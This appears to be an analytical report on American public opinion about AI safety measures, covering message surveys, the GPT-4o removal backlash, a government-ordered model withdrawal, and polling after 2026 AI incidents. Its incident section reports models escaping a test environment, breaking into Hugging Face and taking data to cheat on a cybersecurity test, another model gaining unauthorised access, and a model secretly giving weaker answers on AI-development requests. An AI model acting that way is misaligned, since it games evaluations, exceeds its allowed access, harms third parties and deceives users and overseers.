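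Anger at data centres is most likely to help AI safety when a politician makes safety rules a condition for building them. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, came close to this when he said officials should approve no more data centres until there were "federal-level guardrails" (OPB, *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*, 2026). But those guardrails could cover electricity and water rather than the AI models. Without such a condition, campaigns against data centres will probably produce better planning rules and compete with AI safety for volunteers and legislators' time.

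### Which messages move people

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risks, ran a US survey to test which topics campaigners should raise to build pressure for AI safety rules. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes how 1,063 people compared 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction.

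The survey used best-and-worst choice, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling:

1. The respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
2. They pick the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to.
3. They do this 15 times with different sets, so each message comes up three or four times per person on average.
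4. The researchers combine everyone's choices into a score for each message, then average the scores by theme.

A simple way to calculate the score is:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

With 1,063 people, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score 0.20. The method has an advantage over ratings because someone who would rate every message 9 out of 10 still has to pick a best and a worst.

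Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. The messages about children were the most consistent, doing well whatever their wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, with most of their support coming from Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People were more likely to pick the inequality, mental health and extinction messages as least persuasive. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score. Extinction ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among those aged 18 to 24.

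*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers several psychological explanations besides the fact that people avoid thinking about death. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, so a story about rapidly self-improving AI feels unrealistic. They also remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves, which is easier with a lost job than with a machine takeover. Finally, they judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

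These explanations fit the ranking, but the survey didn't test them. Testing the death explanation would require two messages that differed only in whether they reminded people of dying. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about mass death, yet they did better than messages about extinction, which is some evidence against that explanation. People may find a bioweapon easier to picture than extinction, or the name may be more familiar.

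The scores are also relative. Respondents pick one best and one worst message in each question, so the average score across all messages is always zero, and one theme has to come last even if all six work well. Adding six dull messages about copyright law would probably raise the extinction theme's score without making anyone more likely to act on it.

The survey's main weakness is that it recorded which message people picked, not whether they later took any action, such as signing a petition or calling an office. It also had no comparison group that read nothing. The Seismic Foundation's own focus groups give a reason to doubt the top result. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

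A British trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm had the highest index score, at 100, compared with 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Jobs did much worse than in the American test, and the Seismic Foundation hadn't included environmental harm, which is also one of the main things people dislike about data centres.

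### The case for speaking plainly about extinction

Extinction came last in two separate studies, so a campaign that only wants signatures should probably lead with something else. One reason to talk about extinction anyway is that a movement that recruits people over a different problem may get a law that solves only that problem. For example, when an interviewer asked Mamo how politicians could respond to workers' fears, Mamo suggested training and possibly rules on AI-related layoffs. Those are sensible answers to a worry about jobs, but they would do nothing to stop a company from losing control of a powerful system.

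Supporters of softer messages reply that people who get involved out of concern for children's safety will learn about the larger risks, and that laws on product harms can create testing and reporting systems that regulators later extend. Both could happen, but neither message test followed participants long enough to show whether they do.

Some campaigners think extinction is the main danger. If they talk only about jobs and children, opponents can accuse them of hiding their real aim, and the campaigners could lose trust just when a bill reaches a vote.

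In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about the harms AI is already causing. This is good evidence against the common objection that extinction warnings distract people from those harms, at least in the short term. It doesn't show that the extra worry leads to political action, which the Social Change Lab found extinction messages were weak at prompting.

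In another randomised experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read short stories about AI risks, some focused on an individual victim and others on statistics. All the stories raised concern, but those about a victim raised it more, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, even though it was the only one set in the future. Campaigners could therefore describe a possible catastrophe through one person's experience of it, without pretending to be worried about something else.

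A message that fails with the public may still persuade legislators in a private meeting, especially on technical rules that few voters follow. A three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, used extinction warnings to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Legislators can spend an hour on the argument and act on it directly, whereas a voter gives an advertisement a few seconds.

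## Which safety measures are most likely to meet public resistance?

A law requiring independent testing would barely affect someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails, though they might wait longer for the next version. Other safety measures would involve withdrawing a product that people use, reading their conversations or checking their passports. These measures could anger a public that otherwise supports regulation, and general polls about regulation are little help in predicting that reaction.

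### Losses, freedoms and disasters that never happen

People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this loss aversion, and a common rule of thumb is that losses count about double. Suppose a company replaces a chatbot with a safer one that is 10 points better at answering questions but 6 points less warm, on a scale where the user values both kinds of point equally. The user is 4 points better off on paper. But if losses count double, the result is:

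10 − (2 × 6) = −2

The user feels worse off. The finding that losses weigh about twice as much as equal gains comes mostly from experiments with modest sums of money, and estimates vary, so the ratio may not hold for chatbots. Loss aversion still explains how a better product can annoy the people who receive it.

People also resist having a freedom taken away, a reaction psychologists call reactance. Removing an option can make it more attractive. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites experiments in which people resisted an openly coercive restriction more than the same limit when it arose passively. It also cites research suggesting that people adapt more easily to software changes they can opt into.

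Safety measures may also meet resistance because voters can't see the harm they prevent. If a testing law stops the release of a model that would have helped someone make a virus, voters notice the delay and the paperwork but not the outbreak that was avoided. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra similarly found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparation.

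### What happened when OpenAI removed GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). The software developer Simon Willison noted that users got no transition period (Willison, 2025). On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers (Willison, 2025). By 12 August all paying users could choose it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

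Many of the complaints were personal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, in a post that got 10,000 upvotes. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it as a tool, for example at work. These two groups overlap, and 59% of the posts didn't fit any of Lai's categories.

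Lai also looked for signs of reactance by searching the posts for words about lost choice and about rights. Of the posts with coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. But only 31 posts used coercive words, and just 16 of those mentioned rights. Posts that mentioned lost choice in milder terms were no more likely than the rest to mention rights. The finding fits reactance but is weak evidence for it, because people who already think a company has violated their rights may also be more likely to write "forced".

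Wu followed the protest for longer and collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Of these, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship with the model, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. Wu used a language model to classify the posts, so these shares are approximate.

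Both studies covered only people who posted under a protest hashtag, so they help explain why the protesters were angry but not how many users agreed with them. The accounts in Wu's study averaged about ten posts each, but only 36% of American adult citizens in YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) said they post on social media very or somewhat often.

OpenAI tried again in 2026, announcing on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered more of the warmth and customisation that users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and there were more #keep4o posts around the February retirement than in August, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

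The company therefore gave in to the smaller hashtag campaign and ignored the larger one. The August change affected far more people because GPT-4o had been the default until the day it disappeared. By February, most of them had stopped using it. The 0.1% figure probably understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. Even so, 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, enough for a loud campaign.

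The case is good evidence that removing a familiar model without notice can cause a backlash strong enough to change a company's decision. It is weaker evidence about how people would react to safety measures, because OpenAI presented the August change as a product upgrade. The company listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, but some protesters thought their bond with GPT-4o was good for them, so a safety explanation might have offended them further. Subscribers could also threaten to cancel, and that threat would put much less pressure on a government that had ordered the withdrawal than it put on OpenAI.

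### Three days with Fable 5

The US government did order a withdrawal in June 2026, but the public had much less reason to mind. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 widely on 9 June. On 12 June, the government cited national security and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It restored access on 1 July.

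No pollster seems to have asked the public about the withdrawal, and there is no clear sign of a campaign like #keep4o. The recorded reactions come mainly from people who work with AI. Willison (2026) wrote, "Well this is nuts." The law firm Steptoe advised businesses not to let anything critical depend on a single model. Anthropic itself said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company and the administration had reached a fragile truce by July.

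The government's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does not show that people accept such measures. Few had time to become attached to Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. An order to withdraw a model that millions of people had used for a year, with no equivalent available, would be a better test.

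### Age checks, identity checks and monitoring

Some safeguards work only if a company knows who its users are or what they are asking for. An age limit on companion chatbots requires a way to tell children from adults. A company that wants to stop people from getting help with a bioweapon has to check what they type. These measures conflict with privacy, which most Americans already expect AI to harm.

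Users have already objected to safeguards that changed or weakened a model's answers. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could route a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, whichever model the user had picked. Wu found that routing, safety mechanisms and similar changes were the main subject of 4,540 posts, or about 8% of those classified.

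Fable 5 met a similar reaction within hours of its release. Fortune (2026) reports that critics had found a paragraph in a 319-page safety document saying the model would give weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development without users knowing. *Here's why Anthropic launched and shut down Claude Fable 5* (2026), a brief report in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, says users also complained about mandatory 30-day data retention, but doesn't say how many.

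Because of reactance, an open restriction can provoke resistance immediately, so a company may be tempted to hide it. If users find out later, they will object to the secrecy as well as the restriction.

Public opinion on surveillance is clearer. The think tank AEI describes an April 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. In that poll, 77% were at least somewhat concerned about the federal government pressing technology companies for unrestricted access to their products for mass surveillance. But the question described an alarming form of monitoring, and someone who objects to it might still accept a company scanning for requests about nerve agents.

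Age checks have a more sympathetic purpose, since many Americans worry about children's safety online. In most markets, OpenAI has introduced age prediction, which tries to identify users under 18. It presents this as a step towards giving adults more freedom. That could reduce reactance, because adults would get something in return. But the system has to assess adults too, and some will resent being misclassified as minors.

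Identity checks could also make other measures less disruptive. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality in June, it could have let Americans keep using Fable 5. A pollster could ask people whether they would rather show identification or risk losing access to a model. Without such evidence, the prediction that adults would strongly resist identity checks for chatbots is an inference from their general dislike of surveillance.

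### A pause that delays a cure

A pause on training more powerful models would let people keep using the models they already had, so at first it would do little to trigger loss aversion or reactance. This may be one reason a pause is fairly popular in polls.

The drawbacks would appear later, and people would probably mind them most in medicine. In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans recruited through YouGov, according to *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. Helping people with disabilities came next, at 36%, while technological progress and an easier life each had 23%. Anthropic has an interest in showing that people have high hopes for AI, but the large lead for curing diseases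 is still informative.

If a pause in AI development delays a treatment that people have never heard of, they will probably see the delay as a forgone gain, which hurts less than a loss. That could change once patients read about a promising drug and learn that the pause is holding up the AI system its developers need. Opponents of the pause could then put a particular patient on television, while supporters would have to point to a disaster that hadn't happened.

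Economic costs are easier to overlook. Suppose a two-year pause means that a household earning $80,000 misses a 1% rise in income each year. Its income would be about $800 lower in the first year and $1,600 lower in the second than it would have been without the pause, but it wouldn't receive a bill for the difference. Some workers might welcome the delay, since 64% of people in Anthropic's survey were worried about AI taking jobs.

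No major poll seems to have asked people to choose between a pause and a specific medical advance. CBS News found that people were optimistic about scientific advances and also wanted to slow AI development, but they may hold both views because nobody has made them choose. The prediction that resistance would grow during a long pause is therefore based on psychology rather than polling data. Resistance would also depend on how the pause was designed. An exemption for specialised medical systems, with a published list of the projects it protects, would leave opponents with fewer examples of delayed medical research.

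### Limits that a rival might ignore

International limits raise the fear that a rival will cheat, since Americans can't see whether China is complying. A safety rule at home doesn't have this problem, because a national regulator can inspect the companies it covers. Americans who believe their country leads in AI could also see a treaty as giving up something they already have, so loss aversion would make them less willing to support it.

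In the seven-country conjoint experiment, neither American nor Chinese respondents favoured international rules. Opposition to regulation doesn't explain this, since *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who favoured international cooperation even when it limits national sovereignty were more supportive of international AI rules, which suggests that part of the resistance reflects general attitudes to international cooperation more than views about AI.

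The experiment didn't describe a rival breaking its promises, so it can't show how much that fear matters. It also didn't test whether inspections would reassure people. A follow-up experiment could describe the same treaty to randomly assigned groups, with or without a reliable way to catch cheating. If support were much higher when inspections were included, negotiators would know that people objected to the risk of cheating rather than the treaty itself.

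### When a measure gets a party label

Voters can't study every bill, so many follow politicians they trust. Half the country could therefore reject a safety measure because leaders of the opposing party support it.

Opinion on AI safety has mostly not split along party lines so far. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that left–right ideology did not predict support for regulation or preferences between different kinds of regulation. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports a July survey that found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. According to Labow, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to prioritise human control of AI, protecting workers and technological innovation. The parties differ more on environmental harm and competition with other countries.

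A dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration in early 2026 suggests how this could change. They disagreed over whether the company could restrict the government's use of its AI, for example for domestic surveillance. Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", as AEI recounts, and the government moved to penalise it. A public opinion memo from the think tank ITIF (2026) reports a poll from 25 February.

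| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on how AI tools can be used should stand, even if the government wants to use them differently | 73% | 65% | 8 points |
| Companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance, rather than having to give the military full access | 58% | 43% | 15 points |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (asked of people aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% | 18 points |

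The gap was widest on the question about an actual political dispute. But the last row leaves out people who hadn't heard of the dispute, and those who had may be more partisan than average. The second question also mentions the military, which could affect the parties differently. Republicans were still divided over the penalty, with 44% calling it necessary and 16% unsure.

A party label can reduce support for a safety measure among either party's voters, as Democrats' less favorable response to government testing in the AI Policy Institute's survey may show. Supporters of a testing law may therefore want prominent sponsors from both parties before the first speeches, because voters will then find it harder to see the law as one party's.

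### Does growing reliance raise resistance?

*The Closing Window* predicts that dependence on AI will make restraint harder. The GPT-4o protests fit this prediction but can't test it, because the studies collected posts only from people discussing the removal. A proper test would compare how many people objected among those who had relied heavily on GPT-4o and those who had barely used it.

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) argues that once users become attached to a model, its developer has less time to make safety changes without provoking a revolt. Naito compares four cases. Safety filters on the image generator Stable Diffusion and the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 mainly drew complaints about performance, accuracy or cost. Changes to the companion app Replika in 2023 and the removal of GPT-4o drew reactions closer to grief. The pattern is plausible, but a single author chose and rated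 the cases.

Attachment may also vary between countries. Naito classified 150 posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-4o's removal, and 78% of the Japanese posts expressed attachment, compared with 38% of the English ones. The sample is too small to show that Japanese users in general were more attached, but it suggests that a company could misjudge the reaction abroad if it looked only at English-language posts.

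*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to respond well to people's emotions can lead its users to oppose its removal. On this view, attachment is a safety problem because it makes a faulty model harder to withdraw. Users who believe a model has feelings would have another reason to defend it.

Other evidence suggests that people who rely on AI are not generally more resistant to safety measures. In the surveys so far, heavy users of AI were only slightly less likely than non-users to want more regulation. Many ChatGPT users had relied on GPT-4o for months, but almost all were using something else by January 2026. Most people seem to depend on having a good assistant rather than on one particular model. If businesses follow Steptoe's advice and spread their work across several models, they will mind less when one disappears.

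Shutting down all the leading AI models at once would affect people who depend on AI in general, including those who don't care which model they use. Nobody has yet tested how the public would react to a government doing this. Public resistance is plausible when products that people depend on are suddenly removed, but current polls give little reason to expect it for testing or licensing laws.

### Ranking the measures

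The ranking below is based on how many people would object to each measure and how strongly. Each measure is ranked as if it were already in force, because people may welcome a proposal but dislike living with it. The ranking is a judgement, and the middle rows could easily be in a different order.

| Measure, from most to least resistance | Likely resistance | What rests on data | What rests on inference |
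|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly removing a model that many people have used for a long time | High | Users protested and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days | People would react similarly if the reason were safety |
| A long pause on more powerful AI | Low at first, high if people blame it for delaying a treatment | Curing diseases is Americans' most common hope for AI | Resistance would grow as the pause went on |
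| Identity checks and monitoring of adults' conversations | Fairly high | Most Americans worry about mass surveillance, and some users object to hidden safeguards | These worries would carry over to checks by AI companies |
| International limits | Moderate | Americans have no clear preference for international rules, and Chinese respondents prefer national ones | Fear of a rival cheating would increase resistance |
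| A testing or licensing law that one party adopts as its own | Moderate overall, high in the other party | The parties divided over the penalty on Anthropic | A safety law would divide them in the same way |
| Age checks on companion chatbots | Fairly low | Many Americans fear that AI will harm children's safety online | Adults would accept some inconvenience to protect children |
| Removing a model with notice and a good replacement | Low, apart from a small and angry group | OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests | A government order would meet a similar reaction |
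| Independent testing before release | Low | Large majorities support it in polls, even if development slows | Support would last if the delays were short |

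## How does opinion move after accidents and warnings?

One serious accident could change the order of that list. Political scientists call a sudden harm that draws attention to a public problem a focusing event. John Kingdon popularized the term in the 1980s, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed it. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. He calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get. An event's effects may take two years to appear.

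In Kingdon's account, a new law needs a problem that people recognise, a worked-out solution, and politicians willing to act. An accident supplies only the problem. If a bill requiring AI testing is already written when an AI system causes serious harm, its supporters can say that it would have prevented the harm. The opportunity to pass it is usually short, and opponents try to slow the debate until alarm fades and people start asking what the bill would cost.

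### Why one accident leads to a law and another doesn't

In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. According to *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997), public outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results. A reactor core partly melted, but little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, so there was no visible damage like oil-covered birds on a beach. Americans were also already divided over nuclear power, and each side could interpret the accident to fit its beliefs.

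*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that interest groups often try to widen or contain the debate after a disaster, and that the results depend on the type of event and on which groups are active in that field. AI companies already have lobbyists and a well-funded super PAC, so a safety group that starts recruiting after an accident may be too late to influence the debate.

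Birkland once thought that focusing events help people identify the real problem, but now considers that view incomplete. A large disaster becomes a symbol, which each group interprets in the way that best suits its aims. After an AI accident, one group might demand a pause, another might demand better computer security, and a third more money for the companies it trusts.

### What three nuclear accidents did to American opinion

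CBS News asked Americans several times whether they approved of building more nuclear power plants.

| When | Approved |
|---|---|
| July 1977 | 69% |
| April 1979, just after Three Mile Island | 46% |
| 1986, after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine | 34% |
| 2008 | 57% |
| March 2011, just after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan | 43% |

Approval was 12 to 23 points lower after each accident than in the previous reading shown. But the first two readings are 21 months apart, so support may have started to fall before Three Mile Island. The gap between the 1979 and 1986 readings is even longer. A majority approved again by 2008, though these five readings can't show when or why support recovered.

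Gallup found no drop in support for nuclear energy a year after Fukushima. In a poll it finished days before the accident, 57% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy for electricity, and the figure was again 57% a year later. CBS found a drop of 14 points, but it polled within days of the accident and asked about new plants rather than nuclear energy in general. Both results are consistent with a shock that faded within months.

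Support in Gallup's poll then fell to 44% in 2016, with no new accident to explain it. Gallup suggested that cheap petrol had made people less worried about energy supplies. By 2025 support was back up to 61%. Ordinary changes in the economy may therefore have moved American opinion more than the disaster in Japan did.

### Why countries reacted differently to Fukushima

The effect was larger and lasted longer in Japan. In the weeks after the accident, the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked people what they thought of nuclear energy at the time and what they had thought before the accident. Japanese support fell from 62% to 39% by this measure. The real drop may have been larger, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Opponents of restarting Japan's reactors outnumbered supporters in the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper's polls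 until February 2023, when 51% favoured restarts. By then, the war in Ukraine had pushed up energy prices.

In the same international survey, support for nuclear energy fell by about eight points in both Germany and France. Before the accident, about a third of Germans had supported it, compared with about two-thirds of the French. Germany closed eight reactors within months and set 2022 as the end date for the rest, while France kept its nuclear programme.

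Germany also had a nuclear phase-out plan ready. An earlier government had made it law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures only months before Fukushima. The Green party was strong, and a state election was due 16 days after the accident. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear plants, so a phase-out there would have been much more disruptive.

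In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, Italians rejected new nuclear plants by about 94% to 6% in a referendum. Italy had already closed its reactors after a referendum that followed Chernobyl. In Britain, Wouter Poortinga and colleagues (2013) found that attitudes to nuclear power barely changed after Fukushima.

An AI accident could easily have the same uneven effect. People in the country where it happened might change their minds for a decade, while people elsewhere might lose interest within a year. A small change in opinion could still lead to a law in a country where most people already want one and a bill is ready.

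### The AI incidents and warnings of 2026

In 2026, several AI incidents and public warnings came between rounds of repeated polls, so researchers can compare results from before and after as a rough natural test of how such events affect opinion. The dates below come mainly from *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

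| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access while running inside the company. A researcher learned of it from an email the model had sent. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported an unusually automated cyberattack. |
| 20 July | OpenAI said it had shut down an internal system that had got out of its test environment. |
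| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. |
| 8 September | The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed. |
| Days later | Hubinger's estimate that AI had a better than one in ten chance of killing everyone within ten years made news around the world. |

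SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) says people were briefly alarmed by that estimate and then went back to using chatbots. This is a blogger's impression, but it can be checked against polls.

The Hugging Face incident began when OpenAI's models tried to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had put them in a restricted environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in a service for downloading approved software, used it to get into other OpenAI systems, and then reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, broke in, and took information that improved their scores.

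The incident only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was new and alarming, but the damage was limited and no victims were easy to picture. Experts also disagreed at once about what it meant. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs a company that tests models for deception, called it "an important wake-up call" about loss of control. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who said the agent had "not gone rogue" and had cheated to do what it was asked.

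The public might never have heard the full story. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Unlike an oil spill, which is hard to hide, an AI model's escape may be known only to its company. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. That version gives supporters of stricter reporting a ready proposal of the kind Kingdon describes.

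### What repeated polls found

Polls that repeat a question are the best evidence of change, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare and that most surveys are snapshots. Several pollsters asked the same question before and after at least some of the 2026 events. One was UMass Poll, which asked about Donald Trump's handling of AI (*Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction*, 2026).

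| Question | Results over time |
|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% in December 2025, 66% in October 2026 |
| AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7% in December 2025, then 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October 2026 |
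| Trump has handled AI poorly (UMass Poll) | 50% in March 2026, 57% in September 2026 |

The share of Americans who expect AI to do them more harm than good hardly changed between March and September, despite the Hugging Face attack and the extinction warnings. It had already risen 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026 in Quinnipiac University's polls. Over that period, the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good than harm fell by four points. Much of the rise may therefore have come from people who had been undecided.

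A two-point drop is too small to count as a real fall. When a pollster compares two separate samples, the margin of error for the change is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂)

With 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error on the change between them is about 4.4 points, before allowing for weighting. The true change could have been between a fall of about six points and a rise of about two. A large rise in worry about daily life is therefore unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

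This question might also be a poor way to detect an effect. A person can be frightened by a model that hacks another company and still expect AI to be useful for recipes and spreadsheets. Concern about human survival might be a better measure, but the September Quinnipiac University Poll, which put it at 73%, has no earlier figure for comparison.

The importance people gave AI changed much more than their opinions of it. The share who put AI among their top five issues rose by four points in the eight months to August, even though the Hugging Face disclosure came during that time. It then rose by ten points in two months, around the time of the September warnings. If Navigator Research interviewed about 1,000 people each time, even the five-point rise from August to September is more than chance would normally produce. AI still ranked far below the cost of living, which 61% chose.

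These figures suggest that the September warnings may have drawn more attention than an actual attack by an AI system. The attack may also have prepared people to take the warnings seriously, and the polls can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the attack.

YouGov (2023) found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023 that AI could end the human race, and 43% were that November. YouGov reports that concern was already increasing in 2025, well before the Hugging Face attack. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the long-term rise was almost entirely among liberals, whose concern went from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest reading, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A frightening event that everyone interpreted the same way would probably have raised concern in both groups.

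Comparing polls that asked different questions can suggest a change in opinion that didn't happen. In October 2025, a Yahoo News/YouGov poll found that 53% of adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely in a poll of 29 May to 3 June 2026. Then, a week after Coxon resigned, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The polls used different questions and samples, which is a simpler explanation for these numbers than fear halving and then more than doubling in under a year.

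### Why these comparisons can't isolate one cause

In 2026, Americans were also hearing about data centres, electricity prices and an election campaign in which candidates argued about both. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers with this fear rose seven points in a year, to 27%. Any of these could have increased support for regulation by six points, even if no agent had gone rogue. Navigator Research's two readings on regulation are also ten months apart, so they can't show whether support rose in January or September.

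Trump's rating on AI in the UMass Poll could also have fallen because voters had become unhappier with him in general. The poll came out only six days after Coxon resigned, so many respondents may have answered before hearing about the resignation.

It is also unclear how opinion would have moved without the incidents. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI rose by about a point a month. If that rise had continued, the share would have reached about 61% by the end of September, eight points above the actual result. The rise had probably already slowed before the incidents, because otherwise they would seem to have made people less worried, which is hard to believe. The estimated effect of the incidents therefore depends on whether a researcher assumes a steady trend or none, and the polls don't show which assumption is right.

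A better design would use a survey that was already under way when the news broke. Suppose a pollster interviews 500 randomly chosen people on 19 and 20 July, and another 500 on 22 and 23 July. The groups should be similar except that only the second could have read OpenAI's disclosure, so a difference in their answers would probably be due to that news. This method only measures the immediate reaction. To see whether it lasted, the pollster would have to ask again months later, when other events would also have affected people's answers.

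The second round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. If the center asks the same people again, it can measure how individuals' opinions changed after the summer, but it would have trouble separating the effect of the Hugging Face attack from that of the September warnings.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the September warnings. British voters weren't in the middle of an American election, so their growing worry makes it less likely that American politics alone explains the change in opinion. But they were also reading about AI and jobs, which could also have worried them.

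### Do governments need a warning shot?

Many people concerned about AI assume that governments won't act on its largest dangers until something terrible happens. They think it will take a warning shot, meaning an AI incident serious enough to alert people to a larger danger but not itself the catastrophe. Some say they hope for one. They have a reasonable historical case, since Congress discussed one bill for 14 years and finished it only after an oil spill.

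In 2026, some campaigners replied that oil spills and reactor accidents are the wrong comparison. They argued that politicians could wait for those disasters before acting because their own lives weren't at stake. Advanced AI could kill everyone, including the people in power, and there may be no smaller disaster first. Leaders who understood this would prepare in advance, as governments do for war. These campaigners see inattention as the obstacle and think deliberate campaigns or minor incidents can overcome it. Job losses might also create enough pressure for restraint without any accident.

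Supporters of this reply point to nuclear weapons. Governments recognised the bomb's power before anyone had built one, and soon after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted nuclear disarmament. But when the American government grasped the danger, it responded by building the bomb first. The disarmament proposals came only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they failed. The two countries and Britain signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis brought them close to war. Leaders who understand a threat to their lives may act sooner, but they may race to build the dangerous technology instead of holding back.

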